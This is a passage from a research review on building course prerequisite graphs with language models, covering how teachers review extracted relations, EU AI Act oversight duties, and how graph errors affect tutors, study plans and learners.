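| Jin and colleagues, 5,269 concepts | 4,882 | 27 hours | 13.9 million | 77,000 hours |

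The 20-second figure is an assumption, and a reviewer who opens the slides to check each relation will need longer. At two minutes each, checking the 282 relations would take more than nine hours. In the largest graph, a reviewer could skip most pairs because they combine different school subjects. Even so, a normal review covers only the relations that the model returned.

Reviewers can correct triples as well as delete them. In the merge sort example, deleting the three wrong triples raises F1 from 0.63 to 0.75. If the reviewer instead corrects the direction of the reversed edge and deletes only the other two, recall also improves and F1 reaches 0.82. A review form that offers only "valid" and "invalid" doesn't allow this correction.

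Reviewers can also look for omissions without going through every pair. For each concept, a teacher can read the listed prerequisites and ask what else a student needs to know first. At a minute per concept, this takes under three hours for the 172-concept graph, and the time grows in proportion to the number of concepts rather than its square. The teacher will still miss some prerequisites, especially those that seem obvious to them.

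### Choosing which pairs to show the expert

Aytekin and Saygın (2024), in *ACE*, present a web application that puts the most promising pairs first. It does not extract concepts. The expert supplies a list with a short description of each, and the software estimates how much each description relies on the other concepts. It cuts the description into pieces of ten words, compares the embedding of each piece with that of another concept's name, and adds up the similarities:

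$$r(A,B)=\sum_{j}\text{sim}(\text{piece}_j\text{ of }A\text{'s description},\ B)$$

A high total suggests that $B$ helps a reader understand $A$. The software ranks each pair by the larger of $r(A,B)$ and $r(B,A)$ and leaves the expert to decide the direction. Aytekin and Saygın explain that the two totals can be almost equal. In their example, the descriptions of linked lists and trees each mention the other concept. Because the formula adds similarities instead of averaging them, it tends to give higher totals to concepts with long descriptions, whether or not they have more prerequisites.

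The expert then decides whether the first concept is a prerequisite of the second, the reverse, or neither. If earlier answers already connect two concepts, the software skips that pair. For example, once the expert has said that function calls come before recursion and recursion before merge sort, the software does not ask about function calls and merge sort.

This saves work, but it can hide a mistake. Suppose the expert has correctly put recursion before backtracking and then accidentally puts merge sort before recursion. The graph then implies that merge sort is a prerequisite for backtracking, and the software will never prompt the expert to review that pair. Aytekin and Saygın acknowledge that one invalid edge can create many invalid paths.

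They tested the method on a machine learning graph with 141 concepts and 9,870 possible pairs. Using only the top half of the ranked pairs, the application recovered about 90% of the prerequisites in the reference graph, counting indirect ones. Averaged over different amounts of work, it recovered 68%, compared with 39% when it showed the pairs in random order.

No expert took part in this test. The simulation assumed that every answer was correct, so precision was perfect by design, and it counted the questions saved rather than the hours. Half of the ranking still contains 4,935 pairs. The software can skip at most 1,255 of these, the number of indirect prerequisites in the reference. At 20 seconds per question, the expert would still need between 20 and 27 hours. A perfect ranking would put the 331 direct prerequisites first, and the expert could confirm them in under two hours.

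A language model produces a much shorter list, but with more gaps. Aytekin and Saygın gave GPT-4o-mini the opening of each concept's Wikipedia article for another set of pairs, 40% of which were prerequisites. It found 61% of the prerequisites, and 87% of the pairs it accepted were right. Their own score, used as a classifier, found every prerequisite, and 46% of the pairs it accepted were right. They reasonably prefer high recall because an expert can remove false positives. But accepting every pair would also find every prerequisite, with 40% of the pairs right, so their score saved the expert little work on this test.

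### Does review make a graph better?

Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge graph validation by integrating LLMs and human-in-the-loop*, compared nine ways of combining people, language models and older filters to check a graph that software had extracted from 6.7 million computer science papers. Its triples are research claims, such as one method outperforming another, and the reviewers were researchers, not teachers. But a course team faces the same choice the study tests: a person can check every triple, check only selected ones, or leave the checking to a model.

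The original system already used two filters: a classifier trained on triples that appear in many papers, and a check that each relation connected permitted types of concept. Tsaneva and colleagues took 3,600 triples, including some that the filters had rejected and some made wrong by randomly swapping a name. Three senior researchers had labelled each triple, and their majority vote was treated as the correct answer.

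For the first experiment, Tsaneva and colleagues simulated a human reviewer by picking one of the three senior researchers' answers at random. For the second, they recruited four advanced PhD researchers to judge triples from a sample of 600. These reviewers could open the source papers and ask a colleague when in doubt. The table shows F1 in percent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet wherever a model took part:

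| Arrangement | Simulated reviewer | PhD researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Original filters only | 77 | 75 |
| People replace the filters | 87 | 64 (estimated) |
| People check everything the filters pass | 81 | 56 |
| People check only triples found in few papers | 80 | 72 |
| People decide when model and filters disagree | 82 | 79 |
| Model rechecks uncertain triples, no people | 80 | 79 |
| Model replaces the filters | 71 | 69 |

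Every arrangement with only human reviewers improved on the filters in the simulation, but made F1 worse when the reviewers were PhD researchers. Tsaneva and colleagues expected some drop because the simulated reviewer had helped to create the right answers, and they also point to the difference in seniority. Helping to create the answers can raise a reviewer's score a lot. If three people label triples by tossing a coin, each will still agree with the majority 75% of the time.

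The published figures also show what went wrong. The filters passed 300 of the 600 triples, of which about 219 were right and 81 wrong. Here is what happened when different reviewers checked those 300:

| Reviewer | Wrong triples removed | Right triples removed |
|---|---|---|
| PhD researchers | about 53 | about 100 |
| GPT-4o | about 51 | about 51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 36 | about 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 24 | about 17 |

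The PhD researchers removed nearly two correct triples for each incorrect one. GPT-4o removed almost as many incorrect triples and half as many correct ones, although it judged them in batches of 100 without seeing the papers. A triple counted as correct if the senior researchers had accepted it. A PhD researcher who had just read the source paper may sometimes have been right to reject such a triple, so some of the apparent mistakes may reflect a stricter standard.

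Tsaneva and colleagues conclude that a hybrid works best, with people deciding only when the model and the filters disagree. An and colleagues cite the study for this result. But one of the fully automatic arrangements is the same except that the model's answer stands whenever there is a disagreement. Comparing the two shows what the people added:

| Model | Simulated: model decides | Simulated: person decides | Real: model decides | Real: person decides |
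|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77 | 81 | 77 | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80 | 82 | 79 | 79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 82 | 77 | 78 |

With real reviewers, F1 rose by one point for Llama and not at all for the other two models. So most of the improvement over the filters came from adding the language model, at least with these reviewers and this reference. Current models are much stronger than the three in the study, which makes it harder for a hurried reviewer to improve the results.

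A teacher may be better than the PhD researchers at judging what the course covers. For example, a lecturer who postponed recursion until after merge sort knows the order of these topics without looking it up. A teaching assistant who checks someone else's course is closer to the PhD researchers' position.

Sending people only the disagreements reduces their workload. In the second experiment, they judged 61 to 75 of the 600 triples, depending on the model. But nobody reviews an error that the model and the filters both accept. In a course graph, the true but unsupported triple about quick sort could easily be one of these errors. Reviewers should therefore also see a random sample of the edges on which the checks agree.

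Reviewing and revising triples before they enter a graph can reduce the share that are unsupported. *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (2026) compares a plain graph with one that has a "governance layer", which can reject or revise proposed triples. In a blinded check, annotators judged 34 of 40 triples found only in the governed graph to be at least partly supported, compared with 25 of 40 found only in the plain graph. The gap is 22.5 percentage points, but with such small samples the true gap could be from about 4 to 41. The comparison covers the layer as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, comes from human reviewers.

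The same difficulty affects studies of software diagrams, which, like knowledge graphs, consist of named boxes and typed links. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams*, a systematic review from 2026, found several studies in which human involvement improved the output, but none of these comparisons used controlled conditions with matched baselines. The versions with human involvement may have been better for other reasons, such as extra rounds of prompting.

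### Accepting too much

The PhD researchers rejected too many triples by the senior researchers' standard, but a reviewer can also accept too many. One cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer already seen. A reviewer who reads "recursion depends on merge sort" may look for a way it could be true instead of independently working out which concept depends on the other.

Tsaneva and colleagues mention the risk that reviewers will rely on a model too much or too little, but their experiment does not measure it. The PhD researchers worked from a spreadsheet that listed each triple, the types of its two concepts and its source papers. The study then reused their judgements across the different arrangements. The study therefore cannot show whether seeing the model's verdict would have changed those judgements.

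Other evidence on anchoring is indirect and mixed. The five people who assessed a model judge for Shi and colleagues saw its scores first and called 97.5% of them reasonable. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports less agreement. Five experts first rated 249 triples from papers on children's mental health, and GPT-4.1's ratings matched theirs exactly in 81% of cases. The experts then validated GPT-4.1's judgements of two later processing steps and agreed with 80% and 84% of them. Strong anchoring should have raised agreement well above 81% in the second task. But the two tasks differed too much to test this properly, and experts who know they are evaluating a judge may be more critical than a teacher approving a graph at the end of the working day.

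Even moderate over-acceptance makes a reviewed graph less accurate. Suppose 56 of the 282 relations in the lecture graph are wrong, and two reviewers each spend an hour and a half checking the graph. If one catches 80% of the errors, 11 are left and 95% of the remaining relations are right. If the other catches only 40%, 34 errors are left and 87% of the remaining relations are right, yet both graphs count as human-verified.

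The design of the review form may affect how many errors people catch. *PersonaPath* shows experts a proposed arrow between two concepts and asks them to approve it. Aytekin and Saygın show two concepts with a box for each direction, which forces the expert to choose a direction and should make reversed arrows easier to catch. However, their form also displays the software's score, which could encourage the expert to accept highly ranked pairs. Hiding the score until the expert has answered would avoid this.

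A course team can measure over-acceptance by reversing 20 edges in a graph that a teacher has already approved, then giving the graph to other teachers who know the course. Half of them would see the arrows, and half would see only the names of the two concepts for each edge, in random order. If the first group misses more of the reversed edges, the arrows are influencing its judgement. Timing both groups would also show whether the arrows save time.

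### The case for light review

Medhat and colleagues defend their graph as a starting point that takes little effort to produce and that an instructor can audit, without claiming it is the only correct structure. Ma and Chen (2025) go further, writing that language models can produce meaningful content for concept maps "with minimal human oversight". The argument for light review is that a graph with some errors may be good enough, and that most teachers would never have time to make one without a model.

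The argument is right about speed, but the saving is smaller than 82 hours suggests, because nobody who can draw a graph from their knowledge of the course would build it by considering every pair. Wang and colleagues' annotators spent over 200 hours mapping 24 courses. If that is the total, each map took eight or nine hours, which is still much longer than an hour and a half of checking. Abu-Rasheed and colleagues also say that starting from the model's output saves teachers considerable time, but they did not measure it. A teacher who has to reorganise a poor draft could lose much of that saving.

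The evidence that light review produces a better graph than drawing one by hand is much weaker. Wang and colleagues' best system found 34.7% of the experts' edges. If a reviewer deleted every edge that did not match the experts' maps and kept the rest, precision would be 100%, recall would still be 34.7%, and F1 would be about 52%. People who drew new maps for three of the courses reached 55% against the same kind of reference. Even flawless deletion would therefore leave the model's maps slightly behind the hand-drawn ones, because deletion cannot restore missing edges.

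Those maps show broader and narrower concepts, not prerequisites, and a more recent model would give reviewers a better draft to start from. The result still suggests that reviewers can best use the time they save by looking for omissions. Checking the 282 relations and then asking what is missing for each of the 172 concepts would take about four and a half hours, roughly half the time it takes to draw a map by hand.

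A small graph is generally worth reviewing in full. An instructor could check all 47 edges in Medhat and colleagues' graph in 15 minutes, and every possible pair of topics in a working day. Light review makes more sense for a graph with thousands of concepts, or for one that a teacher uses only to get an overview of a course.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these include systems that decide on admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education suits a student, or monitor students for cheating during tests. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. The Act also mentions "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Schools and universities that use such a system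 must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A course graph alone probably falls outside these rules, because it describes a subject and does not evaluate anyone. A tutor that uses the graph to evaluate what a student has learned probably falls under them, because the Act explicitly includes evaluations that steer a student's learning. The provider would then have to consider errors in the graph as part of the whole system. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for educational systems of this kind, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

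## What extraction errors do to tutoring, recommendations and learners

Some errors stay in a graph even after a teacher has reviewed it. How much they matter to a student depends on how the software uses the graph.

### How an error reaches a student

Take a student who fails merge sort exercises because recursion is still unclear. The three main kinds of error have different effects:

| Error in the graph | Study plan | Diagnosis | Tutor's answer |
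|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed edge: recursion depends on merge sort | Merge sort comes before recursion | Recursion never comes up | "Recursion builds on merge sort" |
| Omission: no edge between the two | Either topic may come first | Recursion never comes up | Mentions recursion only if the model adds it |
| False triple: the pivot is part of merge sort | Usually no change | May suggest reviewing pivots | Explains a step that merge sort doesn't have |

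A reversed edge also harms a student who is stuck on recursion itself, because the software suggests reviewing merge sort. If the planner unlocks a topic only after the student has mastered its prerequisites, this student has to master merge sort without understanding recursion. *GraphRAG-Induced Dual Knowledge Structure Graphs for Personalized Learning Path Recommendation* (2025) points out that trouble with one concept in such a rigid sequence can disrupt everything after it.

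An omitted prerequisite is harder to notice. The software finds no weak prerequisite, so the student gets more merge sort exercises and never learns what is wrong. *Efficient Variational Graph Autoencoders for Unsupervised Cross-domain Prerequisite Chains* (2021) favours high recall, reasoning that learning an extra concept is better than missing an important one. This takes students more time, since the graph its model recovered for computer vision tends to have more and longer paths than the experts' graph.

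The SQL platform that AlRabah and colleagues built shows how information in a graph can reach a student. In their example, a student used NATURAL JOIN where the question needed a subquery with explicit joins. The platform classified the error under JOIN and GROUP BY, and the question was linked to joins, GROUP BY and HAVING. The software can then follow the graph's edges to prerequisites that the student may need to revisit. This process can fail if either an edge or the error classification is wrong. Experts rated the platform's error diagnosis at 3.28 out of 5.

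Duplicate nodes can also lead this platform to recommend reviewing material a student has already mastered. The platform counts a concept as mastered once a student has answered at least one linked question correctly, and it recommends concepts with low mastery for review. If "INNER JOIN" and "InnerJoinEquiJoin" are separate nodes, a student who has shown mastery of the first may still be advised to review the second.

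Some systems pass graph errors on to students more directly than others. In the database design tutor from *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course*, fixed rules turn the graph's relations into follow-up suggestions. A wrong relation would mislead every student who reached the concept involved, so the instructor has good reason to curate all the relations by hand.

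### The chance that a whole study path is right

A study path uses several relations in a row, so its reliability is lower than that of a single relation. The experts who rated the SQL graphs called 63.8% of triples fully correct and 92.6% at least somewhat correct. If a path has three relations and their errors are independent, the chances that all three meet each standard are

$$0.638^3\approx 0.26\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.926^3\approx 0.79$$

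Real paths are often longer. The paths sampled from the experts' computer vision graph usually had 5 to 10 concepts, and so 4 to 9 relations:

| Relations in the path | All fully correct | None invalid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 93% |
| 3 | 26% | 79% |
| 4 | 17% | 74% |
| 9 | 2% | 50% |

Independence means that an error in one relation does not change the chance of an error in the next. This assumption is doubtful, because neighbouring relations share a concept and often come from the same lecture. If software has wrongly merged two concepts into one node, every edge of that node may be wrong. A model that misinterprets which way the arrow should point will reverse many edges at once. Errors that cluster like this spoil fewer paths than the same number of independent errors would, so a given path is more likely to be right.

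Without assuming independence, one can still set limits. If each of three relations is right with probability $p$, the chance that all three are right lies between

$$\max(0,\ 1-3(1-p))\qquad\text{and}\qquad p$$

Under the stricter standard, this range is 0% to 64%, so the 26% figure depends heavily on the assumption. Under the looser standard, the range is 78% to 93%, and 79% is close to the worst case.

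Both calculations also assume that the relations in study paths are as reliable as the ones the experts rated. The experts rated both "part of" and "depends on" relations, but a study path mainly uses "depends on", and experts from both courses found reversed edges of that type. The looser standard may also be too generous, since a "somewhat correct" relation can still put two topics in an unhelpful order.

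These figures also exclude omissions. By the same arithmetic, a model that finds 70% of a course's prerequisite relations finds every relation in a chain of three only 34% of the time. Otherwise the chain has a gap, and a planner that works backwards from the student's goal may stop there.

### Errors in measures of the whole graph

Teachers and researchers also use graphs for summaries, such as how many topics a course has or how closely those topics are connected. Cai and O'Connor (2025), in *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, measured how extraction errors distort such summaries. Their source texts were social registers, printed books that list prominent people and their clubs. They used registers for Denver, Rhodesia and 13 southern US states, and had a correct graph for each.

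They converted the scanned pages to text with four programs and extracted the memberships with seven language models, which gave 28 graphs for each register. They then grouped the graphs by F1 and compared them with the correct ones. These are the average errors:

| Measure | F1 of 0.92 or more | F1 of 0.76 to 0.84 | F1 of 0.40 to 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of clubs per person | −1% | −5% | −7% |
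| Average shortest path in the largest connected part | +1% | +4% | +11% |
| Share of nodes in the largest connected part | −2% | −8% | −17% |
| Density of links between people who share a club | −5% | −21% | −40% |
| Number of communities (densely linked groups) | +13% | +72% | +134% |
| Number of disconnected parts | +47% | +179% | +270% |

The number of clubs per person and the average path length were robust. The number of disconnected parts was badly biased even in the best graphs, although Cai and O'Connor describe its error in those graphs as only slightly higher than the other measures' errors. They conclude that most measures are reliable when F1 exceeds about 0.92.

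The extracted graphs fragmented because many errors created new nodes. In a sample of wrong memberships from the Denver register, 67% contained a small spelling mistake in a name, so the name became a new person or club in the graph.

This part of the result probably carries over to course graphs. Typed slides cause fewer spelling mistakes, but a lecturer's varying terms can split a concept just as misspellings do. The number of disconnected topics in an extracted course graph may therefore reflect the extraction more than the course.

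The threshold of 0.92 is harder to apply. Course graphs rarely come near it, and GPT-5.2 reached only 0.76 on prerequisites in the introductory computing course. More importantly, Cai and O'Connor's graphs have a single relation type, and club membership has no order, so their study can't show what a reversed edge does. A student also follows one particular path, and many individual paths can be wrong even when the average path length is nearly right.

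Cai and O'Connor also tried to reproduce these distortions by adding artificial errors to the correct graphs. The usual method, random changes to nodes and edges, often got even the direction of the distortion wrong. Errors modelled on the real ones got the direction right more often but exaggerated the size at least fourfold. Reversing random edges in an approved course graph is therefore a poor way to estimate how much harm a model's own errors would do, though it is a good way to test whether a check or a reviewer catches reversed edges.

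### Wrong and irrelevant triples in a tutor's answers

Many AI tutors use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up material relevant to a question and adds it to the model's prompt. Plain retrieval looks up passages of text, while graph-based retrieval looks up concepts and relations extracted from the text, so an extraction error can enter the prompt. In an example from *LinearRAG* (2025), a sentence states that Einstein did *not* win the Nobel Prize for relativity, but an extractor may turn it into a triple in which he did.

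A model can often ignore triples that have nothing to do with the question. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) tested this on 125 questions by keeping the triples needed for each answer and replacing all the surrounding ones with unrelated triples. The F1 of the answers rose by 0.003, a change well within chance. However, the answers became slightly less faithful to the evidence, which would matter in a tutor that shows students its sources.

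This suggests that irrelevant triples do little harm, but not that false ones are harmless, because the triples that led to the answer were always intact. A false triple that lists the pivot as part of merge sort is more dangerous than an irrelevant one, because it appears to answer a question about the parts of merge sort. The model may also have been able to answer some of the questions without any triples, which would hide any harm from the added ones. It is less likely to be able to do this for questions about a lecturer's own terms or order of topics.

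An error in the graph has no effect until the software uses it. In the report-writing system of Shi and colleagues, about 144 of the 6,014 triples were anomalous, but only seven of those influenced a search before the system corrected them. That system revises its graph as it finds new evidence, but a course graph usually stays the same all term, so an error has many more chances to reach someone.

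Even a graph with few errors can retrieve too much. Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering*, tested both kinds of retrieval on a 628-page university mathematics textbook. GPT-4o-mini wrote one question and answer per page, and two people who had studied from the book selected 477 of them. The same model then answered the questions with different kinds of help, and the score measured how many words its answers shared with the reference answers:

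| Help given to the model | Answer F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.475 |
| Plain retrieval, one page | 0.514 to 0.537 |
| Plain retrieval, five pages | 0.533 to 0.550 |
| Graph-based retrieval | 0.524 to 0.525 |

The ranges for plain retrieval cover five embedding models. All five did slightly better than the graph when retrieving five pages, but two did slightly worse when retrieving one. The graph version put about 47,000 tokens into the prompt for each question, compared with about 3,700 for five pages. Although 47,000 tokens fit easily in a current context window, Chen and colleagues think the extra material overwhelmed the model.

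The test suited plain retrieval, because each question came from a single page and shared 72% of its words with that page. Chen and colleagues expect graphs to be more useful for questions that connect chapters. The result shows the harm of retrieving too much, but they did not check whether the graph's relations were right, so it is unknown how much extraction errors contributed.

*MemGraphRAG* (2026) reports a small experiment in which deleting the 40% of triples that fit the least common patterns in a graph changed answer accuracy from 64.85% to 65.28%. The gain is negligible, but accuracy would have fallen if those triples had been useful.

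### The finance tutor trial

The best evidence that a course graph can help students learn comes from a trial by Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *How to Build an Adaptive AI Tutor for Any Course*. They randomly assigned 76 first-year university students who had never taken a finance course to two AI tutors, 38 to each. One tutor used plain retrieval, and the other added a knowledge graph extracted from the lecture notes. All the students studied the notes alone for three hours, spent 45 minutes with their tutor and then took a ten-point multiple-choice test.

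The group with the graph averaged 6.37 points and the other group 4.71. The difference of 1.66 points is 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect for an educational experiment. With groups this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.5 points.

In the trial, a finance lecturer reviewed every triple, judging whether the relation was correct and useful for learning, and whether important relations were missing. The result therefore applies to a fully reviewed graph, not to unchecked extraction. The paper does not report how many triples the lecturer changed, so readers cannot tell how much worse the unreviewed graph was.

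It is also unclear how much the relations contributed. The tutor finds the five concepts most similar to the student's question, collects every concept connected to them, however distantly, and gives the model the text attached to each. In a graph of one lecture, that could be most of the lecture. The students may have done better simply because the model received more of the notes, and a comparison with a tutor that received the whole lecture would have shown whether this was the reason. The method, as Dong and colleagues describe it, does not use the direction or type of a relation, so a reversed relation would probably have made no difference.

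Studies of other graph-based systems have not yet measured learning. Douidi, Megouache and colleagues (2026), in *EduAI Helper*, tested an assistant with 30 teachers, trainers and master's students, who reported saving 30–40% of their time on tasks such as writing quizzes. AlRabah and colleagues leave the effect of their SQL platform on learning to future work.

### Whether students notice errors

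Errors would do less damage if students caught them. In a survey from *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (2026), 84% of respondents said they had received incorrect or confusing answers from AI tools. But students can only report the errors they noticed, so a survey cannot measure how many they missed.

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built an introductory statistics chatbot and planted specific factual errors in its responses. They gave 177 college students and other adults a textbook, internet access and a button for reporting problems, and paid them a small bonus for reporting errors. Participants still had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025).

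The chatbot's errors also hurt learners' performance on practice problems. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Learners could use the chatbot while solving these problems, so part of the gap may come from copying wrong answers rather than from lasting confusion.

Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four physics solutions by GPT-5.1 and asked whether each was correct. Of the students, 94.7% rejected one wrong solution and 89.5% rejected the other. The paper nonetheless concludes that students "do not reliably detect" hallucinations, which is hard to reconcile with 70 correct rejections in 76 judgments. The students were worse at recognising the correct solutions, which they rejected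 in 16 of 76 judgments.

Deutsch and Oca's students had taken or were taking a relevant course and were prompted by a direct question to look for a mistake. Li and colleagues' learners were new to the material and had to suspect errors on their own while learning it. A student following a study plan is in the same position as the second group, because no tutor asks whether recursion should come before merge sort, and a beginner has no way to know.

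In the statistics study, the chatbot's errors reduced accuracy more for learners who knew less about the subject. Tiffany Li, who led the study, suggests introducing such chatbots only after students have learned the basics. That advice is hard to apply to a prerequisite graph, whose main purpose is to help students who lack the basics.

Omissions are probably the hardest errors for students to notice. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites earlier research showing that feedback is particularly harmful when it marks a wrong answer as right, because students have little reason to question it. A diagnostic tool that misses a weak prerequisite gives similar false reassurance.

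### When errors do little harm

Two experiments on mathematics found that people can learn from faulty explanations. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) gave some participants explanations that contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. These participants learned less than those given correct explanations but more than those who saw only the correct answers.

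In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to receive feedback with errors in none, half or all of its messages, or no feedback at all. Learners whose messages were all correct improved significantly more than those who received no feedback, and so did learners whose messages were all wrong. The learners who received only wrong messages were more confused and took longer, and the researchers suggest that they noticed the errors and thought harder about the problems.

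The trial's summary reports no significant gain for the group with errors in half of its messages. This doesn't prove that occasional errors are worse than constant ones, because the groups may not have differed significantly from each other. But students have less reason to be on guard with a tutor that is usually right, and most course graphs are closer to being usually right than always wrong. Students can also check an algebra step by working it out, but they can't check a prerequisite that way.

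A general warning does not solve the problem. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, told some of 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo that their algebra tutor could make mistakes. Those pupils asked for more hints (1.09 per step compared with 0.75) but made about as many errors as the others. The tutor's hints were always correct, so the experiment could not test whether the warning would help pupils catch a wrong one.

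In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) changed a chatbot's style. Shorter answers helped learners notice logical errors. When the chatbot always sounded uncertain, learners accepted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on what they learned were mixed. For a course graph, marking the individual edges that no teacher has checked may work better than expressing uncertainty about everything.

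### The missing experiment

No trial has varied the accuracy of a course graph and measured what students learned. The finance trial measured learning but used only one graph, which an expert had checked, and the chatbot experiments varied the errors without using a graph. Researchers can therefore only infer the harm from a reversed or missing prerequisite.

Such a trial could give one group a planner that uses a graph corrected by a teacher and another group the same planner with the model's uncorrected graph. The errors should be the model's own, because artificial errors predicted the distortions badly in Cai and O'Connor's study. If resources allow, a third group could use a partly corrected graph, because harm may not be proportional to the number of errors. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people tried to predict an AI system's decisions after seeing explanations that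 were correct 55%, 70%, 85% or 100% of the time. Only the group with fully correct explanations did better than chance during training. That task has little to do with courses, but the result shows that a small share of errors can sometimes stop people from learning.

The trial would need many students. With 38 in each group, as in the finance trial, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.65 standard deviations. The harm from a few wrong edges would probably be smaller, and detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes nearly 400 students per group. A large introductory course that already uses a study planner could provide that many over a few terms.
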